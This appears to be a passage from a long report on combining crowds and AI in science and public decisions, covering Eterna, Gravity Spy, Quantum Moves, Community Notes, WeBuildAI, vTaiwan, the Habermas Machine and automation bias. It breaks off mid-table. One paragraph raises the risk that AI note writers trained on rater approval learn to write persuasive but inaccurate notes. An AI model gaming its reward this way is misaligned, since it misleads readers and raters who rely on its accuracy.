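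For about a decade, Foldit's players helped work out the structures of proteins. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which removed most of the need for this work. Foldit had already moved towards designing new proteins, and it later let players use AlphaFold to check whether their designs were likely to fold as intended.

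Eterna poses a similar problem for RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical base that folds as its bases pair up. Players get a target shape and look for a sequence that will fold into it. *Gamers Solve RNA Structures* (Olena, 2014) reported that more than 37,000 players had helped researchers produce a more accurate algorithm for predicting how RNA folds. Players also wrote a set of 100 especially difficult puzzles, which became a standard test for design software. *SentRNA* (2018) reported that top players could solve all 100, while the best of six algorithms solved 54. It tried to improve on those algorithms by training software on players' strategies.

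By 2026, human designers had lost their lead over AI. In *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning*, Townley, Kladwang and colleagues (2026) describe an Eterna competition on 57 pseudoknots, which are RNA shapes whose paired sections cross. Generative AI matched experienced human designers on most of them in blind laboratory tests. *Generative inverse design of RNA structure and function with gRNAde* reports a 95% success rate for one AI system, the same as for human experts, compared with 70% for other automated methods.

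In November, Panescu, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with *KnitNet*, a system that first proposes 96 sequences for a target and uses prediction software to work out how each would fold. Where the result is wrong, KnitNet identifies the bases involved in related errors and changes them together, because correcting one pair often breaks another. It repeats this until a sequence matches the target or time runs out. It found exact matches for all 57 pseudoknots and, in a longer search, for 97 of the 100 puzzles in a revised version of the players' test. However, the same kind of software guided the search and checked the results, so some of these sequences may fold differently in a test tube. The competition is better evidence that AI has caught up, because its organisers tested real molecules.

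Software can now solve the puzzles that once required Eterna's players, but the players still supply difficult targets, strategies and a human standard for comparison. Townley and colleagues list Eterna participants as co-authors on their paper. Researchers now test new AI systems on puzzles the players wrote.

### Gravity Spy

LIGO's two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, measure gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. They also pick up glitches, short bursts of noise that can hide or imitate a real signal. Between 2015 and 2020, the Gravity Spy project collected more than 1.4 million glitches, over 10,000 for every real event. Scientists sort them by shape to help trace and remove their causes.

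Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gravity Spy* how the project divides this work. A neural network gives each glitch a first label and a confidence score. New volunteers see glitches with high confidence scores and choose between two options. As they do well on gold-standard items, they unlock more classes and harder cases. The most advanced volunteers examine glitches that neither the model nor other volunteers could identify, and look for recurring shapes.

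The team originally planned to save effort by testing volunteers on glitches that the model had labelled with high confidence. Some of those labels were wrong, so the team used glitches that experts had labelled instead.

The model has no label for kinds of glitch it wasn't trained on. Its latest version's validation accuracy of 99.8% covers only the 23 known classes. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) describes a new kind that became common in 2019. The model labelled many of these glitches as "Scattered Light", an older class, or as "None of the Above". Volunteers noticed the shape and named it Crown. LIGO's experts, who could also consult sensors around the detectors, independently identified the same kind and named it Fast Scattering.

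After the team retrained the model with the new class, about 27% of the glitches at the Louisiana detector fell into it, more than into any other class. The team linked these glitches to ground motion from sources such as trains and logging. Zevin and colleagues report that the model performed about equally well whether it learned the class from the volunteers' examples or the experts'.

The Crown case shows that volunteers can match experts while working from pictures alone. LIGO's experts also found the class, however, so the case doesn't show that LIGO needed the volunteers. Paired Doves is stronger evidence of that need. Volunteers identified this class while the project was still in testing. Its glitches resemble the signals of merging black holes or neutron stars, so missing the class could have led to false detections. Volunteers also discovered two further classes during LIGO's second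 observing run.

The volunteers had help from a tool called Similarity Search, which uses the model's measurements to find glitches that look like a chosen one, so a volunteer can collect examples from the whole dataset. People decide which shapes are worth pursuing and which matches belong together. The volunteers' advantage here depends partly on how the team built this model, because a different kind might group unfamiliar glitches by itself.

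Volunteers have drafted more than 30 proposals for new classes, but most participants do far less. Volunteers classify an average of 235 glitches before leaving, but the median is two. Fewer than 12% have posted on the discussion boards, where much of the work on new classes takes place.

### The Quantum Moves retraction

In Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University in Denmark, players moved an atom with a beam of laser light. On screen the atom looked like liquid, and players had to carry it to a target quickly without spilling any. A 2016 paper in *Nature* reported that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed, and that a method based on their strategies beat the leading algorithms.

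Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, answered with a very simple algorithm. It divides the movement into steps, for example 40, and gives the beam a random position at each one. It then goes through the steps in random order, tries all 128 allowed positions for each, and keeps the best one. It stops when a full pass changes nothing. A pass takes a few seconds on a laptop, and many runs settled after about four passes. The algorithm found very good solutions in a few thousand trials, while the best algorithm in the *Nature* paper had used 740 million.

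Sels also explained why players had done fairly well at a problem in quantum physics. The best strategy is close to the one people use every day to move a liquid quickly without spilling it, so players needed no intuition about quantum mechanics.

Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, repeated the test and found that two other standard algorithms also beat every player. Members of the original team disputed this. Grønlund received their code almost half a year after asking for it and found that their algorithm had performed poorly because one formula had a wrong sign (Grønlund, 2020, *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*). The error made the algorithm keep weakening the beam when it should have strengthened it, until the beam could no longer move the atom. With the sign corrected, the algorithm beat all the players' solutions.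 The original comparison was also flawed because the team had refined the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one it tested against them.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request, according to an editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team accepted that it had compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". The team reported that the corrected algorithm performed about as well as the combination of players and computer that the paper had praised.

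The team then tried again with new code and a new game, Quantum Moves 2, which Jensen and colleagues tested on three problems. Players supplied starting points, and a standard algorithm improved them. On the original problem, this worked better than using random starting points with the same algorithm, but Sels's method found equally good solutions without players. On the second problem, random starting points did almost as well as the players'. On the third, the players' starting points did better for some durations and random ones did better for others. Only the players' starting points did well on all three problems, so they may have made the search more dependable. Jensen and colleagues concede that a better way of generating random starting points would probably have solved the original problem too.

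A claim that people beat machines means little if the algorithm they beat was poor. Before relying on such a claim, a designer should test several standard algorithms, give human and machine solutions the same refinement, and let outsiders run the code. Simple checks also help. Grønlund points out that plotting the faulty algorithm's output would have exposed the error. The comparison also has to be recent. Eterna's players did beat the software of their day, but a designer who still relied on the score of 54 out of 100 would be badly misled.

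### Who held the three powers

Volunteers in these projects mostly judged cases or proposed solutions, and scientists decided what the work was for.

| Project | Deciding cases | Setting goals and rules | Stopping or changing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall Catchers | Volunteers vote on each vessel | Researchers | Researchers |
| Foldit and Eterna | Players create whole solutions; scores and laboratory tests select the best | Researchers, though Eterna's players wrote the benchmark puzzles | Researchers |
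| Gravity Spy | Volunteers' votes and the model's score together | Scientists, though volunteers can propose classes | Project team |
| Quantum Moves | Players create solutions; a score ranks them | Researchers | Researchers |

Gravity Spy's volunteers came closest to the second power, because they can propose new classes, and a new class changes what counts as a right answer for everyone, including the model. But a LIGO member decides whether to accept each proposal, and some proposals waited many months. Zevin and colleagues say that some volunteer moderators know as much about the detectors as members of the science team but lack access to LIGO's password-protected records. The newest version of the project gives volunteers more of the data that experts use. Five of the moderators co-wrote the paper.

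Volunteers can always leave, which gives them some influence over the third power. A project that depends on volunteers can ignore one departure but not a large number. Their influence shrinks as models take over more of the work.

### Zooniverse's rules for AI

In September 2026, Zooniverse published its *AI Ethics Framework*, which sets out what volunteers can expect when a project uses AI. About a third of Zooniverse's active projects now use machine learning. Some use it to remove blank images, some train a model on volunteers' answers, aiming to automate the task, and others ask volunteers to correct a model's output.

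In *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, Burgess and Blickhan describe how the platform consulted its volunteers. It held four online workshops in the second half of 2025 for small groups of experts, project leaders and volunteers. Before each one, it sent a survey to everyone on its email list. The first three surveys drew more than 1,000, 1,400 and 1,300 responses, and the last drew 635.

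Respondents' main worry was that AI would lower the quality of the data. They also raised concerns about privacy and the environment, and their attitudes ranged from excitement to outright mistrust. Most thought volunteers should never use AI to help with tasks, or should use it only for very specific ones. Burgess and Blickhan say the surveys were meant to guide the workshops, not to formally study opinion. Respondents were a tiny share of Zooniverse's volunteers and probably cared more than most about the subject.

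The framework asks the leaders of any project that uses AI to be ready to answer five groups of questions:

- **Who** is responsible for the quality and integrity of the data?
- **What** AI techniques does the project use?
- **When and where** does it use them, at what point do volunteers come in, and do the two interact?
- **Why** does it use AI, who benefits, and what would the research look like without it?

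Zooniverse project teams must indicate on the home page whether their project uses AI and explain how and why on its "About" page. Saying only that the results will train a model isn't detailed enough. Zooniverse checks for this information when it reviews a project before launch.

Volunteers can use the information to opt out. If only some of a project's tasks involve AI, the team should label them so that volunteers can choose the others. The framework doesn't require a team to offer a version without AI, so opting out may mean leaving the project. Volunteers also can't fully control how their past answers are used. Projects normally have to publish their classifications within about two years of launch, and others may then use them to train AI. Respondents were concerned about this, but most still preferred open data, and Zooniverse left the policy unchanged.

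The framework also warns against giving machines all the easy tasks, because fewer people could then take part unless the project trained them. When Zoobot retires plain, smooth galaxies early, newcomers lose some of the easiest images to learn from. Gravity Spy deliberately gives beginners glitches that the model already recognises. In an experiment, volunteers who worked up through its levels were more accurate and classified significantly more glitches than those given every class at once. A system that needs skilled people for difficult cases may therefore have to leave them some easy work that a machine could do.

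The framework bans volunteers from using chatbots for help unless a project explicitly allows it, on the grounds that researchers come to Zooniverse for human input. The rule depends largely on volunteers' honesty, but very few respondents said they had used AI this way.

These rules make it easier for volunteers to know what they are contributing to and to object, but they don't give volunteers the power to set goals. Project teams still decide whether to use AI and for what, and Zooniverse's leadership reviews the framework each year after considering volunteers' feedback.

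### What does not carry over to decisions that bind people

A wrong answer in citizen science usually does little harm. If the Stall Catchers crowd flags a healthy vessel, a technician can recheck it, and astronomers can correct a galaxy's label years later. If the earthquake agency makes a mistake, residents can lose their homes or their lives before anyone corrects it.

Scientists can also check many answers objectively. They can make an RNA molecule and measure its shape, or hide a simulated lens among real images. The agency can send an engineer to inspect a building, but a cleared building that stays standing for a year is only weak evidence that it was safe. Even with an objective score, correction can be too slow for a family wrongly shut out of its home. *Nature* retracted the Quantum Moves paper almost three years after Sels published the first rebuttal in 2017.

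Citizen science volunteers have little reason to cheat. A player might want a higher place on a leaderboard, but nobody profits when a crowd classifies a galaxy as smooth. If a crowd were judging whether damaged buildings are safe, a landlord who wanted to keep collecting rent could recruit friends to vote that his building is. Methods that weight votes by reliability assume that people who do well on test items will also be honest about the rest, but someone with a stake in one building could answer every test item carefully and lie only about that building.

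Volunteers who dislike how a project uses AI can join another, but the people affected by an agency's decision, such as the residents of a closed building, can't opt out of its system. Nothing in the citizen-science record shows how to give them a say in the system's rules.

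## Using crowds and AI for public decisions

The earthquake agency cannot determine by inspection how many sound buildings it should close to avoid missing one dangerous one. A tenant with nowhere else to go and a neighbour who walks past the building every day may give different answers without either being wrong, so the agency has no gold-standard items for this question.

The agency would also have to decide who may take part. If it polled the whole city, people in undamaged districts could outvote those who might lose their homes. It would have to decide whose disagreement counts, since a majority vote can override a group that is unanimously opposed. The result would be only advisory unless someone were required to act on it.

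### How Community Notes scores a note

The social network X uses Community Notes to correct misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if the ratings meet its criteria. Anyone can join if their account is at least six months old, has a verified phone number and has not recently broken X's rules.

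The pilot version of Community Notes, launched in January 2021, displayed the note with the most "helpful" ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that contributors tended to support notes from their own political side. X then adopted a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

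Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of it. The software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. μ is the average level of all ratings, and *i*_u is how generous this user is compared with others. *f*_u is the user's viewpoint, and *f*_n is how strongly the note appeals to one end of the range of viewpoints. *i*_n is the note's score, which measures the support that the raters' viewpoints don't explain. X typically requires this score to exceed 0.40.

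The software receives no information about the raters' politics. It estimates all these values together by looking for the ones that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. In practice, the estimated viewpoints run roughly from politically left to right.

Suppose 90 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −0.5, 10 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +0.5, and μ + *i*_u is 0.3 for all of them. A note's values then come from fitting a straight line to its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The line's slope is *f*_n, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus 0.3, is the note's score.

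| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80% | 100% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80% | 20% |
| All 100 raters who find it helpful | 80% | 92% |
| Height of the line at viewpoint zero | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Note's score | 0.5 | 0.3 |

X would display note A but not note B, although more people liked B. Recruiting another thousand left-leaning raters for B wouldn't help it, because they would only confirm the left end of the line. (The example leaves out the penalty, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

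Using a single viewpoint dimension determines whose disagreement counts. Selvam and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that extra dimensions might pick up differences in taste, such as humour or writing style. But if a religious minority has members on both the left and the right, a note that most of them reject could still pass, because their objection doesn't follow the one dimension that the software measures.

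### Effects on sharing, and why notes come late

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied 237,677 posts with notes. Users had reposted these posts more than 431 million times in total. Once a note appeared, it cut the spread of a misleading post by 62.0% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

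One study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note then cuts the remaining 20% by 62%, it prevents only about 12% of the total spread. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies and assumes that reposts and audience grow together. X plans to send a direct message to people who interacted with a post that later received a note, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). The message could correct what they believe, but it wouldn't undo the sharing.

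Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes contributors had written by January 2025, X was displaying 7.9%, and raters had rejected another 4.0%. The other 88.1% had no verdict because too few people had rated them or the raters disagreed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that some displayed notes later disappear, particularly on high-stakes topics.

The main criticism is that the rule fails on the subjects where corrections matter most. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several campaigns, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers used screenshots of changing vote totals as evidence of fraud. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claim, and both people and AI accounts wrote notes about it, but none of the notes passed. Contributors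 also proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts falsely claiming that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. About 2% had reached "helpful" status when DiResta checked.

Supporters reply that notes persuade people because opponents have approved them. Professional fact-checkers can publish without anyone's agreement, but many of the people they want to reach don't trust them. The published notes also seem reliable, at least on the topic researchers have checked most closely. In a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

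This is a good defence of the notes that X displays, but it doesn't address the notes that X withholds. If one side rejects a well-documented fact, the rule leaves the false post uncorrected. A platform can reasonably use such a rule to add context that most readers will accept, but the rule shouldn't be its only protection during an election.

### AI note writers

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes. This follows the proposal in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them.

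*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls on these accounts. A new AI writer first submits 50 practice notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they rejected, divided by the number of its notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

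The limit protects the raters' time, but it also affects what the bots write about. DiResta's bot covers US elections, where few notes pass, so it began writing about health to improve its record. Its notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, but those saying that COVID vaccines are safe got a very negative reception.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own bot on the live platform for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. Human notes reached "helpful" status more often (18.0%, against 13.1% for the bot's notes). However, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

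To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. Li and Bakker then recalculated the notes' scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

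AI accounts took over much of the note writing within a year. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day in the programme's early months. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026, and complained that power was shifting to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that people clearly valued the AI notes, since more and more of them were passing.

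The largest AI writer belongs to X. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for X's parent company, report that their Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. It is open source, uses the same public interface as outside bots, and must meet the same limits. It used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after three ratings.

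They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and there is evidence for that. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. The number of notes displayed each day grew by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if X's bot still wrote 52% of them in September 2026, everyone else together was producing about 11% fewer displayed notes than a year earlier (1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89). Some human writers may therefore have stopped or been overtaken, which is one of the risks Li and colleagues predicted.

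They also warned that a model rewarded for helpful ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The Community Writer is exposed to this risk because X trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful and uses other models to discard drafts that raters seem likely to reject. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker measured whether the AI notes were accurate. Raters can catch a mistake only if they check the sources. Correlated errors would be especially harmful here because one model now drafts notes for so many posts.

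X has since given AI a larger role in writing notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, in which X's model Grok drafts a note and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes. People still decide whether a note appears, but they are increasingly choosing among texts that the platform's own AI has written and selected.

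### Concentrated influence and manipulation

A fifth of the 1.3 million raters on X's Community Notes supply about 80% of the ratings, and the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). The researchers ran X's published code on 184 million ratings, with and without the most active raters. When they removed only the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes fell below the standard for display.

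Nudo and colleagues call the system structurally unstable, a stronger claim than this result supports. About 97% of the displayed notes kept that status when the top ten were removed. The test also let the status of old notes change, whereas X normally fixes it after two weeks. Still, ten people whom nobody had chosen for the job had a decisive effect on thousands of public corrections.

Coordinated groups are a more serious threat. Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 posts by Conservative politicians, including Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their "helpful" status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct.

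A bridging rule makes this kind of suppression easier than promotion, because a group can hide a note by making one side look opposed, but needs real or faked support from both sides to get one displayed. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that coordinated raters could block every helpful note of a targeted kind once they made up about 20% of the crowd. Notes of other kinds were unaffected, so a drop in published notes on one side could reveal the attack.

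People can also fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues simulated a group whose accounts appeared to hold different views, and found that with fewer than ten extra ratings it could have pushed up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores past the threshold. The simulation covered only the core scoring model, not X's other safeguards, such as its search for accounts that vote together.

X added another defence before the researchers published. It now calculates a second score using only ratings it requested from contributors, not those from people who found the note themselves. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate, so they would need many more accounts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and outsiders have not yet tested their account of the defence, though they can test the weakness.

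This work was possible because X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, which helps attackers as well as researchers. Outsiders can use them to find a fault and propose a repair, but X decides whether to adopt it. Asking the crowd to report suspicious accounts would be a weak substitute. La Gatta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than half of the accounts people identified as bots were bots.

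### WeBuildAI: models that vote for people

Community Notes asks people about each note, whereas in WeBuildAI people trained models of their own preferences, and the models voted for them. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed WeBuildAI with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors, such as shops, to organisations that distribute it. For every donation, someone has to choose among hundreds of possible recipients. Choosing a nearby food pantry saves the volunteer time, but a distant one may serve poorer people.

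*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which set out the underlying method, describes the participants as a few dozen stakeholders. They were employees of the charity, volunteers, and representatives of donor and recipient organisations. The process had three main steps:

1. **Compare.** Each person saw pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the donation. The descriptions included travel time, local poverty and how recently the recipient had received food. Many people answered as many as 100 such questions.
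2. **Model.** Software learned how much weight each person gave to each factor. The resulting models predicted their owners' choices between two recipients with roughly 90% accuracy. People could also write their own scoring rules and pick whichever version represented them better.
3. **Vote.** For a new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains, then merges these rankings into one.

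Under the Borda rule, each recipient gets points for its place in each ranking. With four recipients, first place is worth 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. Suppose three of five models put a large food bank first and the other two put it last, while all five put a small pantry second. The pantry wins with 10 points to the food bank's 9. Like the bridging algorithm, the rule can favour an option that everyone finds acceptable over one that a majority likes best.

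*WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) reported that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. When the researchers applied the combined model to past donations, it would have sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers travel further. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been choosing.

One criticism is that a model applies a person's past preferences to new cases. A person who learned that a pantry's refrigerator had broken would stop sending it milk, but their model wouldn't. To address this, the system gives a dispatcher at the charity a list of the highest-ranked recipients, and the dispatcher chooses among them. This protects against bad recommendations, but it also makes the stakeholders' votes advisory.

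The participants had more influence over the rules, because their answers determined what counted as a good delivery. They also helped decide how much weight each group's votes should carry, and gave the charity's employees the largest share. However, the 2017 paper's list of voters includes the people who would eat the food only as represented by the recipient organisations. The charity could also change the system or stop using it.

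The method has attracted more interest as a model for other systems than as a finished institution. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests that people who contribute parts of an AI system could use this voting method to govern it, but the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, an open-source tool for large online consultations, lets participants write the options themselves, whereas WeBuildAI's participants judged options that someone else had described. People submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They can't reply to one another, which removes the usual opportunity for arguments.

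The software builds a table of people and statements, then reduces it to a map on which people who vote alike are close together. It divides them into a few opinion groups and looks for statements that every group supports. A measure that the tool's developers published in 2021 scores each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the groups. With two groups, a statement supported by 80% of each scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while one supported by 100% of the first and 20% of the second scores about 0.20, however large the first group is. The ranking is the same as for notes A and B, but the groups come from the votes on this issue and need not be left and right.

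vTaiwan is the best-known user of Polis, an online discussion platform. Volunteers from the civic technology group g0v started this consultation process with the Taiwanese government after the Sunflower Movement protests of 2014. A consultation opens with a public discussion, often on Polis. Officials, companies and citizens' groups then discuss the points of agreement at a meeting that the organisers broadcast online.

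In 2015, vTaiwan took up the ride-hailing company Uber, which taxi drivers wanted the government to ban. Participants on Polis first divided into supporters and opponents, but both groups supported statements about safety, insurance and fair rules for all drivers. The government used the points of agreement in its negotiations and later created a legal category for taxis that passengers hail through an app. A consultation on online alcohol sales, with about 450 participants, produced recommendations within weeks on a question that had been unresolved for years.

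Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan had considered 26 issues by 2018, and that about 80% had led to some government action. That is a high rate for a voluntary process, but it doesn't show that the consultations caused the action. Issues could go forward only if ministries cooperated, so the 26 were skewed towards those on which ministries were already willing to act.

Critics in Taiwan objected that the government was free to ignore the results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up vTaiwan, considered this its main flaw. The organisers responded by involving the responsible ministry from the beginning and holding the final meeting in public, so that officials would have to explain themselves if they rejected a clear agreement. This makes it politically harder to ignore people, but it doesn't give them a vote on the law, and officials can avoid the pressure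 by not bringing difficult issues to vTaiwan.

Polis has the same weakness to organised opposition as Community Notes. If a campaign recruits enough people to form their own opinion group and they reject every compromise, all the compromises score low because the groups' rates of agreement are multiplied together. Anyone can join an open consultation, so the organisers also can't assume that the groups on the map represent the population. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research suggesting that structured participation on Polis can improve public discussion, but this claim doesn't cover who takes part.

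### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds statements that people already agree on, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine tries to write new ones that they will agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

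The participants worked in small groups, typically of five. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the members the top statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The first model used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members voted again.

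The team compared these statements with ones written by participants assigned to act as mediators. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, and independent judges also found the AI statements clearer and fairer. Members' views moved closer together during the process, by about 8 percentage points on average. On an evenly split question, that is like 4 people in 100 changing sides. Views converged similarly in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

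The 56% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the human mediators weren't professionals, and a skilled mediator might have done better. Moving closer together isn't always an improvement either, because a group can converge on a mistake, and the system didn't check facts.

Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, raised a separate concern that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement even though the decision affects them most. Most groups of five would have no member of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. The experiment partly addresses this concern, because the revised statements gave the critics more weight than their numbers alone would have. But this helps a minority only if the group includes one of its members.

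Members made the final ranking, but only of statements the model had drafted and shortlisted. They could criticise the wording but not change the question, the voting rule or the model, and no authority had to act on what they wrote. The idea of predicting how different people will vote has since reached a working platform. Bakker also co-wrote the 2025 proposal for AI note writers, which suggests training models on the predicted ratings of users with different views.

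### Who could ignore the crowd

Only Community Notes, among these systems, turned the participants' judgments directly into an outcome.

| System | Deciding cases | Setting goals and rules | Stopping, changing or ignoring the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Raters decide which notes appear, but not what happens to the post | X, after public scrutiny of the code | X |
| WeBuildAI | Stakeholders' models recommend; a dispatcher chooses | Stakeholders shape the priorities and the weights; researchers chose the voting method | The charity |
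| vTaiwan | Participants advise | Participants write the statements; organisers and ministries choose the issues | Ministries and the legislature |
| Habermas Machine | Members choose a statement, with no effect outside the experiment | Researchers | Researchers |

Advice can still be useful, but *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process that gives citizens more control over the rules. A committee of citizens defined the kinds of benefit that a public budget should produce, and these became settings in the algorithm that determined which projects got money. Participants then received a "voting receipt" showing how the algorithm had spent their share of the budget.

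Similarly, the earthquake agency could let residents decide, within limits that the engineers consider safe, how many sound buildings it will close to avoid missing a dangerous one. It could choose these residents by lottery, with extra places for the damaged districts. The director should promise in advance either to adopt their number or to publish the reasons for refusing.

The agency should not require opposing groups to agree before it closes a building, because nothing would change if they didn't agree. The same kind of rule on X can leave a false post without a note, but in the city it could leave people living in a building that might fall down.

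## Testing whether a person with the final say controls the outcome

Community Notes and vTaiwan gather judgments from many people, but most organisations that use AI in decisions rely on one person at a time. A model makes a recommendation, and a judge, doctor or engineer approves or overrides it. This reviewer formally has the power to decide each case, but has it in practice only if their own judgment can change the result, which an organisation can test.

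### Automation bias

A reviewer can be present but have no influence because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the two kinds of mistake that result. An engineer makes an error of commission by closing a sound building because the model flagged it, and an error of omission by overlooking a leaning wall because the model didn't mark it.

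The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had simulated the product and made it wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict how a hospital would perform. But every radiologist had the final say, and most still gave the wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong.

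Screen design can make the bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the earthquake agency's engineers can approve a verdict with one click but have to write a paragraph to override it, the form discourages overrides.

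A more reliable model can also make reviewers less careful, as Endsley's "automation conundrum" predicts. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Explanations of the model's advice do not reliably reduce over-reliance. They sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An outline around a supposed crack would let an engineer check it at a glance, but it wouldn't help with a crack the model missed.

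People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. An evaluator can therefore learn little about a reviewer from the number of overrides without also knowing how many were right.

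### When people with AI do better than either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply directly to reviewers.

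The analysis covers synergy and also augmentation, which requires only that people with AI do better than people alone. It measures both with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores, expressed in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone (augmentation) | +0.64 |
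| People with AI against the better of people or AI alone (synergy) | −0.23 |
| Synergy where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
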